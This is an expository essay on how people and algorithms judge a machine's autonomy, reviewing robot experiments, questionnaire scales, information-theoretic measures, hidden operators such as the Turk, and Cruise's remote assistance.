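Suppose the robot turns round after a few steps. It may have made a mistake, changed its goal or finished an errand on the way to somewhere else. Baker and colleagues give the example of a woman who stops in the street and runs back the way she came, perhaps because she has just posted a letter. They built one model in which goals can change and another in which a goal can have smaller goals along the way. They treated a rule based only on low-level motion cues as an extreme case of the first model, in which the goal can change at any moment and the agent's earlier movements therefore reveal little about its current goal.

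In three experiments, Baker and colleagues showed people animated agents moving through simple mazes. People judged an agent's goal while it was moving or afterwards, or predicted what it would do next. The models' predictions fitted these judgements well enough for the researchers to conclude that people infer goals in a roughly rational way, at least in such mazes. People may not carry out the models' calculations, since a simpler process might give similar answers. The mazes also left out much of what makes ordinary behaviour hard to interpret, such as agents' mistaken beliefs about where things are.

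Infants seem to make at least rough inferences of this kind. By the age of one, they expect a shape on a screen to take the most efficient route to its goal, and to change its route if the surroundings change. From any two of the goal, the surroundings and the action, they can infer the third. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended the adult model to social goals, such as helping another agent up a hill or getting in its way.

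Inverse planning is a better account of how observers attribute goals than of how they attribute autonomy. In this model, the observer already assumes that the robot in the corridor is an agent, though Baker and colleagues suggest a later version might have the observer infer this too. The observer also can't tell from the left turn whether the robot set itself the goal of recharging or somebody sent it to the charger.

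### A robot with random tastes

When a robot has a face, observers can judge its autonomy from more than its path. In *Attribution of autonomy and its role in robotic language acquisition*, Förster and Althoefer (2021) analysed what people said to Deechee, a child-like humanoid robot about 1.2 metres tall, while they taught it the names of shapes on boxes. Most of the tutors were university staff or doctoral students, and none were roboticists. The experimenters asked them to imagine that Deechee was two years old.

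In two of the experiments, a program randomly assigned each object a positive, negative or neutral value. The robot Deechee reached for objects with a positive value and rejected those with a negative one, and its facial expression matched. In one of these, the prohibition experiment, holding back Deechee's arm also triggered a negative expression. For comparison, Förster and Althoefer used recordings from an earlier experiment in which the robot displayed no emotions. They searched the transcripts for relevant words, read each sentence that contained one, and sorted the sentences that attributed something to the robot.

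| Remarks per minute about the robot | Rejection experiment (10 tutors) | Prohibition experiment (10 tutors) | No emotional displays (9 tutors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its will, such as what it likes or wants | 2.95 | 2.35 | 0.50 |
| Its emotions | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Its autonomy more generally | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| All three kinds | 3.34 | 2.73 | 0.57 |
| Total number of remarks | 801 | 707 | 54 |

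Tutors remarked on the robot Deechee's wishes about five or six times as often when it displayed emotions. All 20 tutors in the experiments with emotional displays made at least three such remarks, whereas seven of the nine in the comparison group made none. One of the other two made 43 of that group's 54 remarks, so some people will talk about a robot's wishes without much encouragement.

The category that Förster and Althoefer call autonomy hardly changed. It covers remarks that treat the robot as a living thing, for example one that can be hungry or hurt, and remarks about its general preferences. The three experiments produced only 51 such remarks in total, too few to show much. Talk about what Deechee wanted at that moment did clearly increase.

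The tutors also read meaning into accidents. Deechee kept repeating "circle" and "no" to one tutor, who had just called a shape a crescent. One "no" came at the right moment to sound like a correction, and he told the robot not to argue with him. At other times, the vision software appears to have mistaken one object for two with opposite values, so Deechee switched rapidly between reaching for it and rejecting it, which could easily look like indecision to a tutor.

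### How a false attribution can be useful

Matthias Scheutz warned in 2011 that people who wrongly attribute feelings to robots may form one-sided attachments to them. Förster and Althoefer accept this but argue that similar mistaken attributions could help a robot learn to speak.

When a toddler pushes a toy away, a parent might say "no, you don't like that". The parent is putting the child's apparent feeling into words as the child has it, which may be how children learn words such as "no" and "like". Developmental psychologists call these remarks *intent interpretations*.

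Deechee learned in much the same way. Its software picked out the words that tutors stressed and linked them to what the robot was sensing and doing, including its positive or negative value at the time. Tutors often stressed "like", so the word frequently entered Deechee's vocabulary, and the robot used it in later sessions. It could not have learned such words if tutors had named only the shapes.

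Förster and Althoefer suggest that remarks such as "you don't like it" may also help two partners agree on what to do next. A tutor who says this and puts a box down gives the robot a chance to object, if it can.

The argument about learning depends on close timing between the robot's expressions and the tutors' words, which Förster and Althoefer had not yet measured. The tutors were right that something inside Deechee made it reject the triangle, but wrong to take this for a preference, because the experimenters' program had assigned the value at random. The robot benefits from hearing the right words at the right time, so a tutor who knew about the random values could help it just as well.

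### Can't or won't

Observers also attribute more agency to a robot if it seems able to do a task but doesn't. Van der Woerdt and Haselager tested this in *When robots appear to have a mind*, using the psychologist Bernard Weiner's theory of how people judge one another. People tend to feel sorry for a student who fails an exam despite working hard, but they hold him responsible if he fails because he went to parties, since he could have controlled how much he worked.

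The experiment used videos of a small humanoid robot, the NAO, failing at seven tasks. In one task, the robot has to put a toy giraffe in a box. Thirty-one people saw it drop the giraffe on the way, as if it lacked the ability. Another 32 saw it grasp the giraffe properly and then throw it away, as if it were unwilling to make the effort. After each video, participants answered questions about how much the robot controlled the situation and could make its own decisions.

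People who saw an apparent lack of effort rated the robot's agency at 2.80 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.12 among those who saw a lack of ability (*F*(1, 61) = 13.601, *p* < 0.001). People also blamed the robot more for lack of effort (2.04 against 1.55) and were more disappointed in it (1.53 against 1.18). But they were not significantly angrier with it or less willing to help it, as they might have been with a lazy student, nor were they significantly more eager to put it away.

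All of these averages for agency and blame are below 3, the middle of the scale, so the robot that threw the giraffe did not strike people as a full agent. Van der Woerdt and Haselager also suggest that people may have reacted to surprise rather than to lack of effort, because they rated the robot that seemed not to try as less predictable. When the analysis took predictability into account, the differences in blame and disappointment disappeared. The difference in agency remained but was much smaller. It had accounted for 18 per cent of the variation in ratings, and the new *F* value of 4.483 implies about 7 per cent of what was left. (The paper prints 4.4 per cent, which seems to be a slip.)

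The robot that throws the giraffe also shows more skill, since it completes the grasp that the other robot fails at. People may therefore have responded to its competence as well as its apparent defiance. A third version, in which the robot grasps the giraffe and then drops it because of a visible fault in its hand, would help separate these two influences.

### Asking people how autonomous a robot seems

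The simplest way to measure perceived autonomy is to ask for a single rating. Schermerhorn and Scheutz, for example, had students judge whether a robot made its own decisions. Other researchers combine several questions, but they ask about different things. Förster and Althoefer collected examples of these.

| Measure | Example of the wording | What it is mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| EmCorp scale, for robots and virtual agents | "robot is able to autonomously navigate in space" | Movement |
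| Survey about a driverless shuttle | "the vehicle controls itself" | Movement without a driver |
| Study of how a mobile robot moves | "pilot-operated" or "self-propelled" | Movement without an operator |
| Person perception scale | "free", "self-determined" | Self-government |
| Study of gadgets such as a mobile alarm clock | "has free will" | Mental states |
| PHIT-40, for humanoid robots | "looks as if it has its own will" | Mental states |

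The last two are described as measures of agency rather than autonomy, but their wording is much like that of the person perception scale. Researchers tend to ask about movement if the machine resembles a vehicle and about the mind if it resembles a person. If a shuttle then scores higher for autonomy than a humanoid robot, the difference may come from the questions. Questions about navigation also don't apply to a coding agent, which doesn't move.

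*Toward RAPS* (Sousa Silva, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general measure still in development, the Robot Autonomy Perception Scale. People rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree with 15 statements, three for each of five abilities: to sense, plan, act, pursue a goal, and do all this without outside control.

They tried an early version on 76 people who played a game with a robot. The robot collected coloured resources in another place and the player spent them. Each person played three rounds, in which the robot handled its next move differently:

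- It asked the player to choose between three resources. Its average autonomy score was 4.10.
- It proposed one resource and asked for a yes or no. Its score was 4.43.
- It announced what it would collect next. Its score was 4.86.

The robot could have decided alone every time, so when it let the player choose, it exercised less autonomy than it was capable of. People were therefore right to agree less that it "makes its own choices". But they also rated it less able to establish a course of action, although that ability hadn't changed. People might likewise underestimate a coding agent that stops to offer its user a choice between approaches.

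The ratings for sensing and for pursuing goals did not change. Sousa Silva and colleagues had expected the rating for goals to fall, and suspect that their statements about goals were not sensitive enough. These statements also mix two criteria. The first is that the robot intends to achieve goals, which might be true of any robot with a task, and the second is that it can set its own goals, which is much more demanding. Someone who agrees with the first and rejects the second gets a middling average that describes neither opinion.

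It is also uncertain whether the scale measures five things or one. Its internal consistency was high (Cronbach's alpha = 0.928), which implies an average correlation of about 0.46 between pairs of statements if all 15 vary about equally. People might produce that pattern by forming one general impression of the robot and applying it to every statement, and only further testing can rule this out. Sousa Silva and colleagues describe their results as preliminary.

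Researchers can instead analyse what people say while they are with the robot, as Förster and Althoefer did. This records people's reactions as they happen rather than their later opinions, and it avoids prompting them with words like "free will". But the researchers have to interpret what they hear. One tutor warned that a triangle's sharp corners "could hurt you", and Förster and Althoefer counted this as attributing autonomy because she said "hurt" rather than "damage". When a tutor said that "we" don't like the squares, she might have meant herself and the robot, or only the robot. Förster and Althoefer advise scepticism about the exact numbers.

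### Whether people mean it

A tutor who tells Deechee "you don't like the triangle" may not believe that it dislikes anything. The remark could have at least four meanings:

- She believes that the robot has a real dislike.
- She believes that it has no feelings, but that something in its program makes it reject the triangle.
- She is playing along with a story, in which Deechee is a child with tastes.
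- She has no opinion about the robot's mind and finds "like" a handy word for predicting what it will do.

Tutors told to imagine a two-year-old are likely to attribute feelings to the robot. One tutor told the robot, Deechee, that it hated the triangle, which Förster and Althoefer took to be more or less a joke. They acknowledge using "attribution" as shorthand for a remark that indicates one.

Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, point out that people can interpret behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called taking the intentional stance, without thinking that those states are real. For example, adults watching a Donald Duck film understand that Donald is angry with the chipmunks who are after his pancakes, but they don't think he exists.

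One could object that only the tutor who believes Deechee has a dislike has attributed one to it. This seems right if attributing a dislike means judging that Deechee has it, since it's hard to see how anyone could believe something figuratively, as opposed to saying it figuratively. The tutor who is playing along believes that, in the story, Deechee dislikes the triangle, and the one who thinks of the program has a belief about software. On this view, remarks and questionnaire answers are evidence of attributions, sometimes weak evidence, and the same person may talk about what a robot wants and deny on reflection that it wants anything.

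Questionnaires don't remove the difficulty. Thellman and colleagues showed 90 students pictures and short descriptions of a character called Ellis in a kitchen. Ellis was a woman for 47 of the students and a humanoid robot for the other 43. The two groups gave similar ratings for how intentional and how controllable Ellis's behaviour was, though they differed in how plausibly they thought goals and lasting traits explained it. But one of the descriptions was that Ellis "lies about having cooked the dinner". Lying is intentional by definition, so a student who accepted the description had already accepted that Ellis acted intentionally. The students may have been rating what the sentence meant rather than what they thought a robot could do.

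Direct questions at least let people say no. In van der Woerdt and Haselager's study, people chose the lowest option, such as "not at all", in 35 per cent of their answers on most of the scales. The share was 44 per cent for robots that seemed unable to do the task and 26 per cent for robots that seemed not to try. Which video people watched therefore affected how often they flatly denied that a robot had human-like qualities, and this is harder to explain as a figure of speech.

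A better test would give people a reason to be accurate. Experimenters could tell Deechee's tutors that a program had assigned the robot's likes and dislikes at random, and see whether they stopped asking what it wanted. A tutor who believed in the dislikes should be surprised and change how she talks, while one who was pretending could go on as before. Experimenters could also offer tutors money for correct predictions of how Deechee would react if the program were restarted. Someone who believes in a lasting dislike should predict that the robot will reject the triangle again.

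The risk of mistaking a figure of speech for a belief depends on the criterion of autonomy. An observer can literally believe that a robot vacuum cleaned the flat without help, or that a rover picked its own route, and still deny that either has a mind. The risk arises mainly when people say that a machine has goals of its own.

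## What can be computed from behaviour alone

A robot's face would not sway an algorithm as it might a person, but most measures of autonomy need facts that a bystander doesn't have. Fulfilment depends on everything a machine could do, the driving levels depend on what its designers intended, and Huber's count of layers depends on how its program works. Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, points out that someone who meets an unfamiliar machine in use knows none of this. The machine may also act with more or less autonomy than its designers planned. Pittman therefore proposes calculating the machine's level of autonomy from its observed actions.

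### Distance from human behaviour

Pittman's measure compares a machine with people who do the same thing:

1. Researchers record how people perform a task and store their actions, such as turning left, in a table.
2. A sensor records the machine's actions.
3. A program writes both sequences as strings and finds the *edit distance* between them, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into the other.
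4. The distance determines the level. A distance below 2 means level 1, a distance from 2 to 2.9 means level 2, and so on up to level 5, for distances from 5 to 5.9.

A greater distance counts as more autonomy. Suppose that, to turn at a junction, people signal (S), brake (B), turn the wheel (T), straighten it (W) and accelerate (A).

| Car | Actions | Edit distance | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car that drives just like a person | SBTWA | 0 | 1 |
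| Driverless car that brakes before it signals | BSTWA | 2 | 2 |
| Car with a fault that scrambles its controls | AWBST | 5 | 5 |

The faulty car gets the highest level, 5, while the driverless car that behaves like a person gets level 1, the same as a car with a person at the wheel. Pittman treats each level as a minimum, because observation cannot establish a maximum. This makes the humanlike car's score defensible, since its true level may be higher. But it makes the faulty car's score harder to defend, because that car must then be at least at level 5.

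The score also grows with the length of the recording. A car that brakes before it signals is at level 2 after one junction and level 4 after two. After three, its distance is 6, which is beyond the scale. Pittman intends the level to be normalised but gives no step for doing so. The algorithm also calculates a distance only if the machine's set of actions matches the human set, so a driverless car that never signals would get no score.

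Pittman reports no trial of the measure, which is still theoretical. A large distance from human behaviour might at least suggest that no person is in control at that moment. For example, if a car holds its speed more steadily than any driver could, probably nobody is driving it. But this doesn't show that the car is autonomous, because a car that repeats a recorded routine would pass the same test.

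### How well a system predicts itself

Other researchers have tried to measure autonomy without comparing machines to people. Seth (2010), in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality*, counts a system as more autonomous the more its own past helps to predict its future, beyond what outside variables already predict. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010), in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance*, give the calculation. An observer makes two sets of predictions, one from the past of the outside variables alone and one that also uses the system's own past. For a single quantity, such as speed,

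G-autonomy = ln(error variance without the system's own past ÷ error variance with it)

Suppose an observer predicts a robot's speed from the slope of the ground and the wind, with an error variance (the average squared error) of 4. If also using the robot's own earlier speeds lowers the error variance to 1, the robot's G-autonomy is ln(4/1), or about 1.39. If the earlier speeds don't improve the prediction, its G-autonomy is ln(4/4), which is 0.

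Seth tried the measure on simulated predators and prey and found that evolutionary adaptation raised autonomy. That is encouraging, but a runaway trolley would also score highly, because its speed a second ago predicts its current speed very well. *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) describes a similar problem with a related measure, which is positive for the average position of particles that wander at random without affecting one another. The size of this related measure does not indicate how autonomous a system is.

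The score also depends on what the observer counts as outside. Barrett and colleagues give the example of an element with an exact duplicate. If the duplicate counts as an outside variable, the original no longer looks autonomous, because the duplicate's past predicts it equally well. A robot that sends a live copy of its state to a backup computer could lose its whole score this way. Barrett and colleagues solve this by measuring the two elements as a group, but an observer has to know that they belong together.

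### Clocks and lamps

*Reconciling emergences* (2020) restates Seth's condition in terms of information, which gives it the same form as a measure from *Autonomy: An Information Theoretic Perspective* (Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues, 2008). Information here means a reduction in uncertainty, in bits. Learning which of two equally likely things is true provides 1 bit, and learning which of twelve is true provides log₂ 12, or about 3.58 bits. If *S* is the system's present state, *S*′ its next state and *E* the state of its surroundings, the two measures are

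*A*\* = I(*S*′; *S*)

*A* = I(*S*′; *S* | *E*)

*A*\* is how much the system's present state reveals about its next state. *A* is how much that state reveals to an observer who already knows the surroundings and, in the full version, their history. Bertschinger and colleagues recommend *A* if the system cannot influence its surroundings and *A*\* if it fully controls them.

Suppose a clock shows only the hour, and an observer has no idea what time it is. Once a minute, somebody decides at random, with equal chances, whether to press a lamp's button.

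| System | *A*\* (bits) | *A* (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Clock in an empty room | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| Clock beside another correct clock | 3.58 | 0 |
| Lamp that changes between on and off at each press | 0 | 1 |
| Lamp that lights up only after a minute with a press | 0 | 0 |

The clock in the empty room scores as high as any system with twelve states could. On Seth's measure its score has no upper limit, because its own past predicts its future without error. These scores are reasonable if autonomy means working without direct help, since the clock runs itself. But it has no discretion, because it chooses nothing, and it has no goal of its own. A robot that endlessly repeated one routine would also score well, because its past would predict its future.

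The clock's *A* falls from 3.58 to 0 when somebody puts another clock beside it, although it works exactly as before. The lamp that changes at each press has the opposite pattern, because an observer can predict it only by knowing both whether it is on and whether someone pressed the button. Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, explain such cases by splitting the information into parts:

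- *Unique* information comes only from the system's own state. It counts towards both measures.
- *Shared* information is available from either the system or its surroundings, as with the two clocks. It counts only towards *A*\*.
- *Synergistic* information requires knowing both at once, as with the lamp. It counts only towards *A*.

Unique information seems closest to what people mean by independence, but researchers have proposed several ways of calculating it and have not agreed on one.

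Behaviour is also hard to interpret when a system and its surroundings influence each other, as when a robot pushes boxes about and then has to steer round them. A recording may show a strong relationship between the robot's successive states, but not whether the robot or the boxes produced it. Bertschinger and colleagues offer a causal version of their measure that can distinguish the two, but using it requires knowing how the parts interact. Seth's measure has the same problem because it relies on Granger causality, which is based on prediction. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) points out that Granger causality is not a strict measure of causation and that its results depend on the regression method.

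### The same success from different machinery

In *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, Albantakis (2021) compared recorded and causal measures on simulated agents. Each agent was controlled by a neural network with at most four internal units and evolved to follow a path with left and right turns. In the easiest version of the task, the symbols for left and right never changed. In two harder versions, the symbols' meaning varied from trial to trial, so it helped an agent to work out and remember what they meant. Of 150 evolved agents, 97 completed every path.

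When Albantakis calculated a version of *A* from the agents' recorded activity, it was close to 0 bits in the easy version of the task and about 1 bit in the harder ones. It hardly differed between agents that did the same task, so it mainly reflected the task. She then calculated a causal version by setting each network to every possible state instead of waiting for those states to occur. These scores varied considerably between agents, and she concluded that two systems with equivalent behaviour may differ widely in autonomy. The experiment doesn't quite demonstrate this, because the agents all succeeded but used different strategies.

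The extra bit in the harder versions probably came from the agents' memory of which symbol meant left. Whether that bit should count is debatable, because the agents had learned the symbol's meaning from their surroundings. If the calculation covered a long enough history of what an agent had sensed, the memory would count as outside influence and the score might fall to 0. Albantakis objects that *A* could then measure only random noise inside the agent. She also argues that memory gives an agent some freedom from its immediate surroundings. This seems right, since a rover that navigates by a map it made yesterday depends less on help today.

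These calculations use more than behaviour, since a system's state includes its memory and other internal parts. An observer who sees only a machine's inputs and outputs must give the same score to any two machines that respond identically.

The observer also has to decide where the machine ends. In *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) use *A* and *A*\* to search for the boundaries of living things, adding parts to a system for as long as its score rises. They prove that neither score can fall when the boundary widens, so a remotely controlled robot and its operator together always score at least as high as the robot alone. That may be sensible for an ant colony, but it doesn't help an observer tell whether the robot needs the operator.

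### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask which of two kinds of explanation fits a system's behaviour better. A *device* explanation consists of rules for how the system responds to its inputs. An *agent* explanation consists of a goal and the assumption that the system pursues it fairly efficiently, with occasional mistakes. Baker and colleagues' inverse planning took for granted that the thing in the maze was an agent, whereas this method calculates how probable that is. If both kinds of explanation are equally likely beforehand,

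P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) ÷ (P(path | agent) + P(path | device))

They tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle can be explained as a device that responds only to its last move and whatever is in front of it, or as an agent trying to reach one of the balloons. For six paths, the table shows the negative logarithm of the path's probability under each explanation, so lower values mean a better fit.

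| Path | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then goes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

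For the straight path, the unrounded difference of 6.85 makes the agent explanation e^6.85, or about 940, times as probable as the device explanation. Neither explanation fits the random path well, and the device explanation is more probable there, with a probability of only 0.92.

The results depend on what the observer assumes about agents. When Orseau and colleagues analysed the path on which the triangle switches balloons, they allowed agents to change goals. If agents can't change goals, the figure for the agent explanation rises from 30.3 to 92.1, and the triangle is classed as a device. The number of possible goals also matters. If the triangle could have been heading for any of 200 places instead of 4, each goal's starting probability would be a fiftieth as large, and the odds for the straight path could fall from 940:1 to about 19:1.

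The method also doesn't depend on how a system works inside. Orseau and colleagues mention a network from AlphaGo that can choose strong moves without searching ahead. Even so, "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of the network than a list of its millions of settings. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat if the room is too cold" and "keep the room at the right temperature" are about equally simple.

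The experimenter chose the triangle's moves, yet the method gave a probability of almost 1 that the triangle was an agent. The path really was goal-directed, so this was not a mistake, but the goal-directed system was the person. A good score as an agent therefore doesn't show whether the machine works without direct help or where the goal came from.

### Whether the answer depends on the observer

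Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective because it depends on an observer's knowledge and assumptions. They build on Dennett, who contrasted the intentional stance with two other ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, an observer applies the laws of physics to the thing's material parts. From the *design stance*, she expects it to do what it was designed to do. From the intentional stance, she expects it to act rationally on its beliefs and desires. Someone playing chess against a computer can't predict its next move from its circuits, but she can ask which move would help it win.

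Dennett takes the intentional stance towards something because doing so helps to predict its behaviour. The stance may help some observers more than others, since an engineer with the plans of a simple machine needs it less than a stranger does. But its success doesn't show that something is autonomous. It also works well for a remotely controlled robot, because observers can use the operator's beliefs and desires to predict where the robot will go.

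In 2004, the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued that people should judge a system at a stated *level of abstraction*, meaning a chosen set of features to observe. A system is autonomous at that level if it can change its state without directly responding to something outside it. For example, a delivery robot that changes course only on radio command would count as autonomous to a bystander who observes just its movements, but not to an engineer who also observes the radio signals.

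Both are right at their own levels, so stating the levels removes the contradiction. But the engineer's level is better for judging whether the robot works without direct help, because it includes that help.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make a more sweeping argument about agency, which they define as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal:

1. A system has agency only if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to its inputs in pursuit of that goal.
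2. Where its boundary lies depends on a choice. A person using a stick can count as one system with the stick or without it.
3. Whether it is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables the observer includes.
4. Whether it has a goal depends on a principle for separating meaningful goals from trivial ones. Otherwise even a rock has the goal of rolling downhill.
5. Whether it adapts depends on which changes count. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs adapts in one sense and never changes in another.
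6. All these choices are arbitrary.
7. So whether a system has agency depends on an arbitrary set of choices, its *reference frame*.

Abel and colleagues anticipate an objection to the second step, that choosing a boundary only settles which system people are talking about. They answer that the argument doesn't rest on boundaries alone, since the other three conditions also depend on a frame.

The sixth step is harder to accept, because a choice isn't arbitrary just because somebody has to make it. There may be good reasons to prefer one frame to another. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as a possible reason but leave open how to choose. Without the sixth step, the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that a claim about agency is incomplete until it specifies a frame. Claims about speed are incomplete in the same way. A train passenger can be stationary relative to the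 seat and moving fast relative to the track, and neither speed is arbitrary once the frame is clear.

The argument also shows less disagreement between frames than its conclusion may suggest. Abel and colleagues claim only that, in some cases, two plausible choices of variables give opposite answers about whether a system is the source of its actions. They may well be right, but plausible frames could still agree about most systems. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, for example, it is hard to think of a sensible frame in which the wall is the source of its own collapse.

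Some of the dependence on a frame may come from a lack of evidence. Abel and colleagues support the fourth step with the known result that, when inferring rewards from behaviour, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour. They add that behaviour leaves the reward undetermined "without intervention". A working thermostat and one stuck on a single setting can look the same while the weather is steady. Opening a window would tell them apart without a change of frame, because only the working one would respond.

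### One recording, three explanations

Suppose an observer films a delivery robot for a week as it carries parcels along a pavement. The robot may be running a program that decides where to go, playing back a fixed script, or obeying a *hidden operator*, a person who steers it without the observer's knowledge. The problem for any algorithm that has only the film is as follows:

1. A film of finite length shows a finite list of movements.
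2. Someone could have written a script containing exactly those movements.
3. An operator could have chosen the same movements, and so could a program.
4. The three robots would differ in autonomy. The one with an operator depends on direct help, and the one with a script decides nothing.
5. An algorithm that receives only the film must give the same answer in all three cases.
6. So it must be wrong in at least one of them.

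The obvious objection is that the three explanations may be possible without being equally probable. By Bayes' rule, though, the film can favour one of them only if they predict it differently. Suppose the observer initially gives the program a probability of 0.5, the script 0.2 and the operator 0.3. On ordinary trips the three robots behave alike, so each explanation gives the film the same probability, say 0.4, which is then also the film's overall probability. For the program,

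P(program | film) = 0.4 × 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5

The other two probabilities also stay the same, so the observer is no closer to knowing which explanation is right. Another year of filming would not help if the explanations kept predicting the same behaviour.

An observer can judge the robot better by changing its situation and seeing whether it adapts. *Discovering Agents*, by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, gives the example of a mouse that can go left or right on an icy floor to look for cheese. If the mouse is an agent, it should choose differently when the ice changes or when the cheese is usually somewhere else. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of agency on the same idea, that an agent would adapt if its decisions affected the world differently.

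The observer puts a box in the robot's path, at a place she picks at random, and the robot steers round it. The probability of this is 0.9 if a program on board or an operator controls the robot, but only 0.01 if the robot follows a script written in advance, which would avoid the box only by luck. She then blocks the robot's radio link, and it carries on. The probability of this is 0.95 with a program on board or a script, but only 0.05 with an operator, perhaps through another link she doesn't know about.

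| Evidence so far | Program | Script | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| A week of ordinary trips | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| It also steers round the box | 62% | Under 1% | 37% |
| It also carries on without the link | 97% | Under 1% | 3% |

The box nearly rules out the script but leaves the odds of program to operator at 5 to 3. Only blocking the link distinguishes those two. If the robot had stopped when the link was blocked, the probability of an operator would have risen to about 92 per cent.

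Observers can learn from a recording, without intervening, whenever the explanations predict different behaviour. For this reason, researchers have analysed the times at which agents post on Moltbook. However, an operator who knows about such an analysis can imitate a program's timing, whereas it is much harder to steer a robot over a link that no longer works.

Blocking the link tests only for direct help while the link is down. It doesn't show how much the directive left the robot to decide, or who gave the program its goal. The robot's reaction may also be ambiguous, because a cautious designer might program a robot to stop whenever it loses contact. If a robot run by a program and one run by an operator would each stop with a probability of 0.95, stopping doesn't help an observer tell which one it is.

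Many language-model agents rely on a model that runs on a distant server, so disconnecting the network would be useless as a test because it would cut the agent off from its model as well as from any operator. A tester would have to block the messages that people send to the agent while leaving its connection to the model open, which requires access that a bystander rarely has.

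## When apparent and actual autonomy come apart

An observer who can't block the messages between an agent and its operators has to judge by appearances, which can make the agent seem more or less autonomous than it is. *Actual autonomy* is the autonomy a system has on a stated criterion, given what produces its behaviour. *Apparent autonomy* is the autonomy an observer would attribute to it on the same criterion from what she can see.

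Comparing an agent's apparent and actual autonomy makes sense only if we use the same criterion for both. Suppose one person says that an agent posts on a forum "by itself", meaning that nobody presses a button, and another denies it because the agent's owner chose its opinions. They agree on the facts but use different criteria. Unlike actual autonomy, apparent autonomy also varies with the observer. A delivery robot that obeys radio commands may look autonomous to someone who can't detect the signals, but it still depends on its operator.

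### Four combinations

If autonomy means working without direct help, appearance and reality can combine in four ways.

| | Seems to work without help | Seems to depend on a person |
|---|---|---|
| Works without help | A robot vacuum cleans a flat while its owner watches | An AI agent edits an encyclopedia, and readers assume a person made the changes |
| Depends on a person | A humanoid robot chats with visitors while an operator in another room chooses its words | A crane lifts a load while its driver sits in full view |

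Unnoticed autonomy is discussed less than faked autonomy, partly because nobody investigates it until they become suspicious. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) describes a possible case. An agent called Tom wrote Wikipedia articles until editors began to ask whether a person was behind the account, which is now blocked from editing. A blog post in Tom's name says the agent chose the topics itself. A language model's statement about itself is weak evidence, and Tom's owner may have chosen them. But if the statement is true, the editors who first read the articles underestimated both how independently the agent worked and how much discretion it had.

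The same observer can be right on one criterion of autonomy and wrong on another. The owner of a robot vacuum is right to think it cleans without help, but if she also literally believes that it dislikes the hall carpet, she is attributing a goal to it that it doesn't have.

Someone who overestimates a machine's autonomy may rely on it for work that a person was secretly doing. Underestimating it is also risky, because an observer who assumes a person is already in charge may leave the machine unsupervised.

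### Seeming autonomy as a subject in itself

Phenomenology is the branch of philosophy that studies how things appear in experience. One phenomenological account is about *seeming autonomy* and sets aside what goes on inside the machine. It starts from the "uncanny valley", the roboticist Masahiro Mori's hypothesis that people warm to robots as they become more humanlike but feel uneasy about those that are almost human.

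Mori's hypothesis can't explain unease about a machine that looks nothing like a person, such as HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The phenomenological account holds that people experience things as autonomous or as *heteronomous* (governed from outside) before they form any theory about them. On this account, HAL would be unsettling at least partly because people expect a ship's computer to be heteronomous and HAL doesn't seem to be.

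On this view, a visitor who experiences the humanoid robot as speaking for itself isn't mistaken about her experience, even if an operator chose every word. The account therefore helps explain how people react to machines, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to leave a machine unsupervised, because a robot with a hidden operator can seem as autonomous as one without.

### Hidden operators

The best-known machine with a hidden operator was the Turk, a life-size figure in Turkish dress that Wolfgang von Kempelen presented at the court in Vienna in 1770. The figure sat behind a cabinet and appeared to play chess, beating most of its opponents on tours of Europe and America that continued, with breaks, into the 1830s. Before each game the exhibitor opened the cabinet's doors to display clockwork, which seemed to rule out a person inside. A strong chess player hid behind the clockwork on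 a sliding seat and worked the figure's arm once the doors had closed.

In Wizard-of-Oz experiments, researchers have a hidden person operate a robot so that they can learn how people would respond to abilities nobody has built yet, or keep the robot's behaviour the same for every participant. They normally tell participants about the operator afterwards.

Commercial machines often fall between these extremes, because people help them only some of the time. In November 2023 the driverless-taxi company Cruise confirmed that its cars received remote assistance every four to five miles. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said they received it 2 to 4 per cent of the time. The two figures give very different impressions but are consistent. At an average of 12 miles an hour, a car takes about 22 minutes to cover 4.5 miles, and 3 per cent of that is about 40 seconds.

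Which figure matters depends on the question. A car that drives unaided 97 per cent of the time may still complete few five-mile trips without help, so its fulfilment for whole trips of that length would be low. A passenger could not work out either figure by seeing that the driver's seat was empty.

### Telling people that a robot is autonomous

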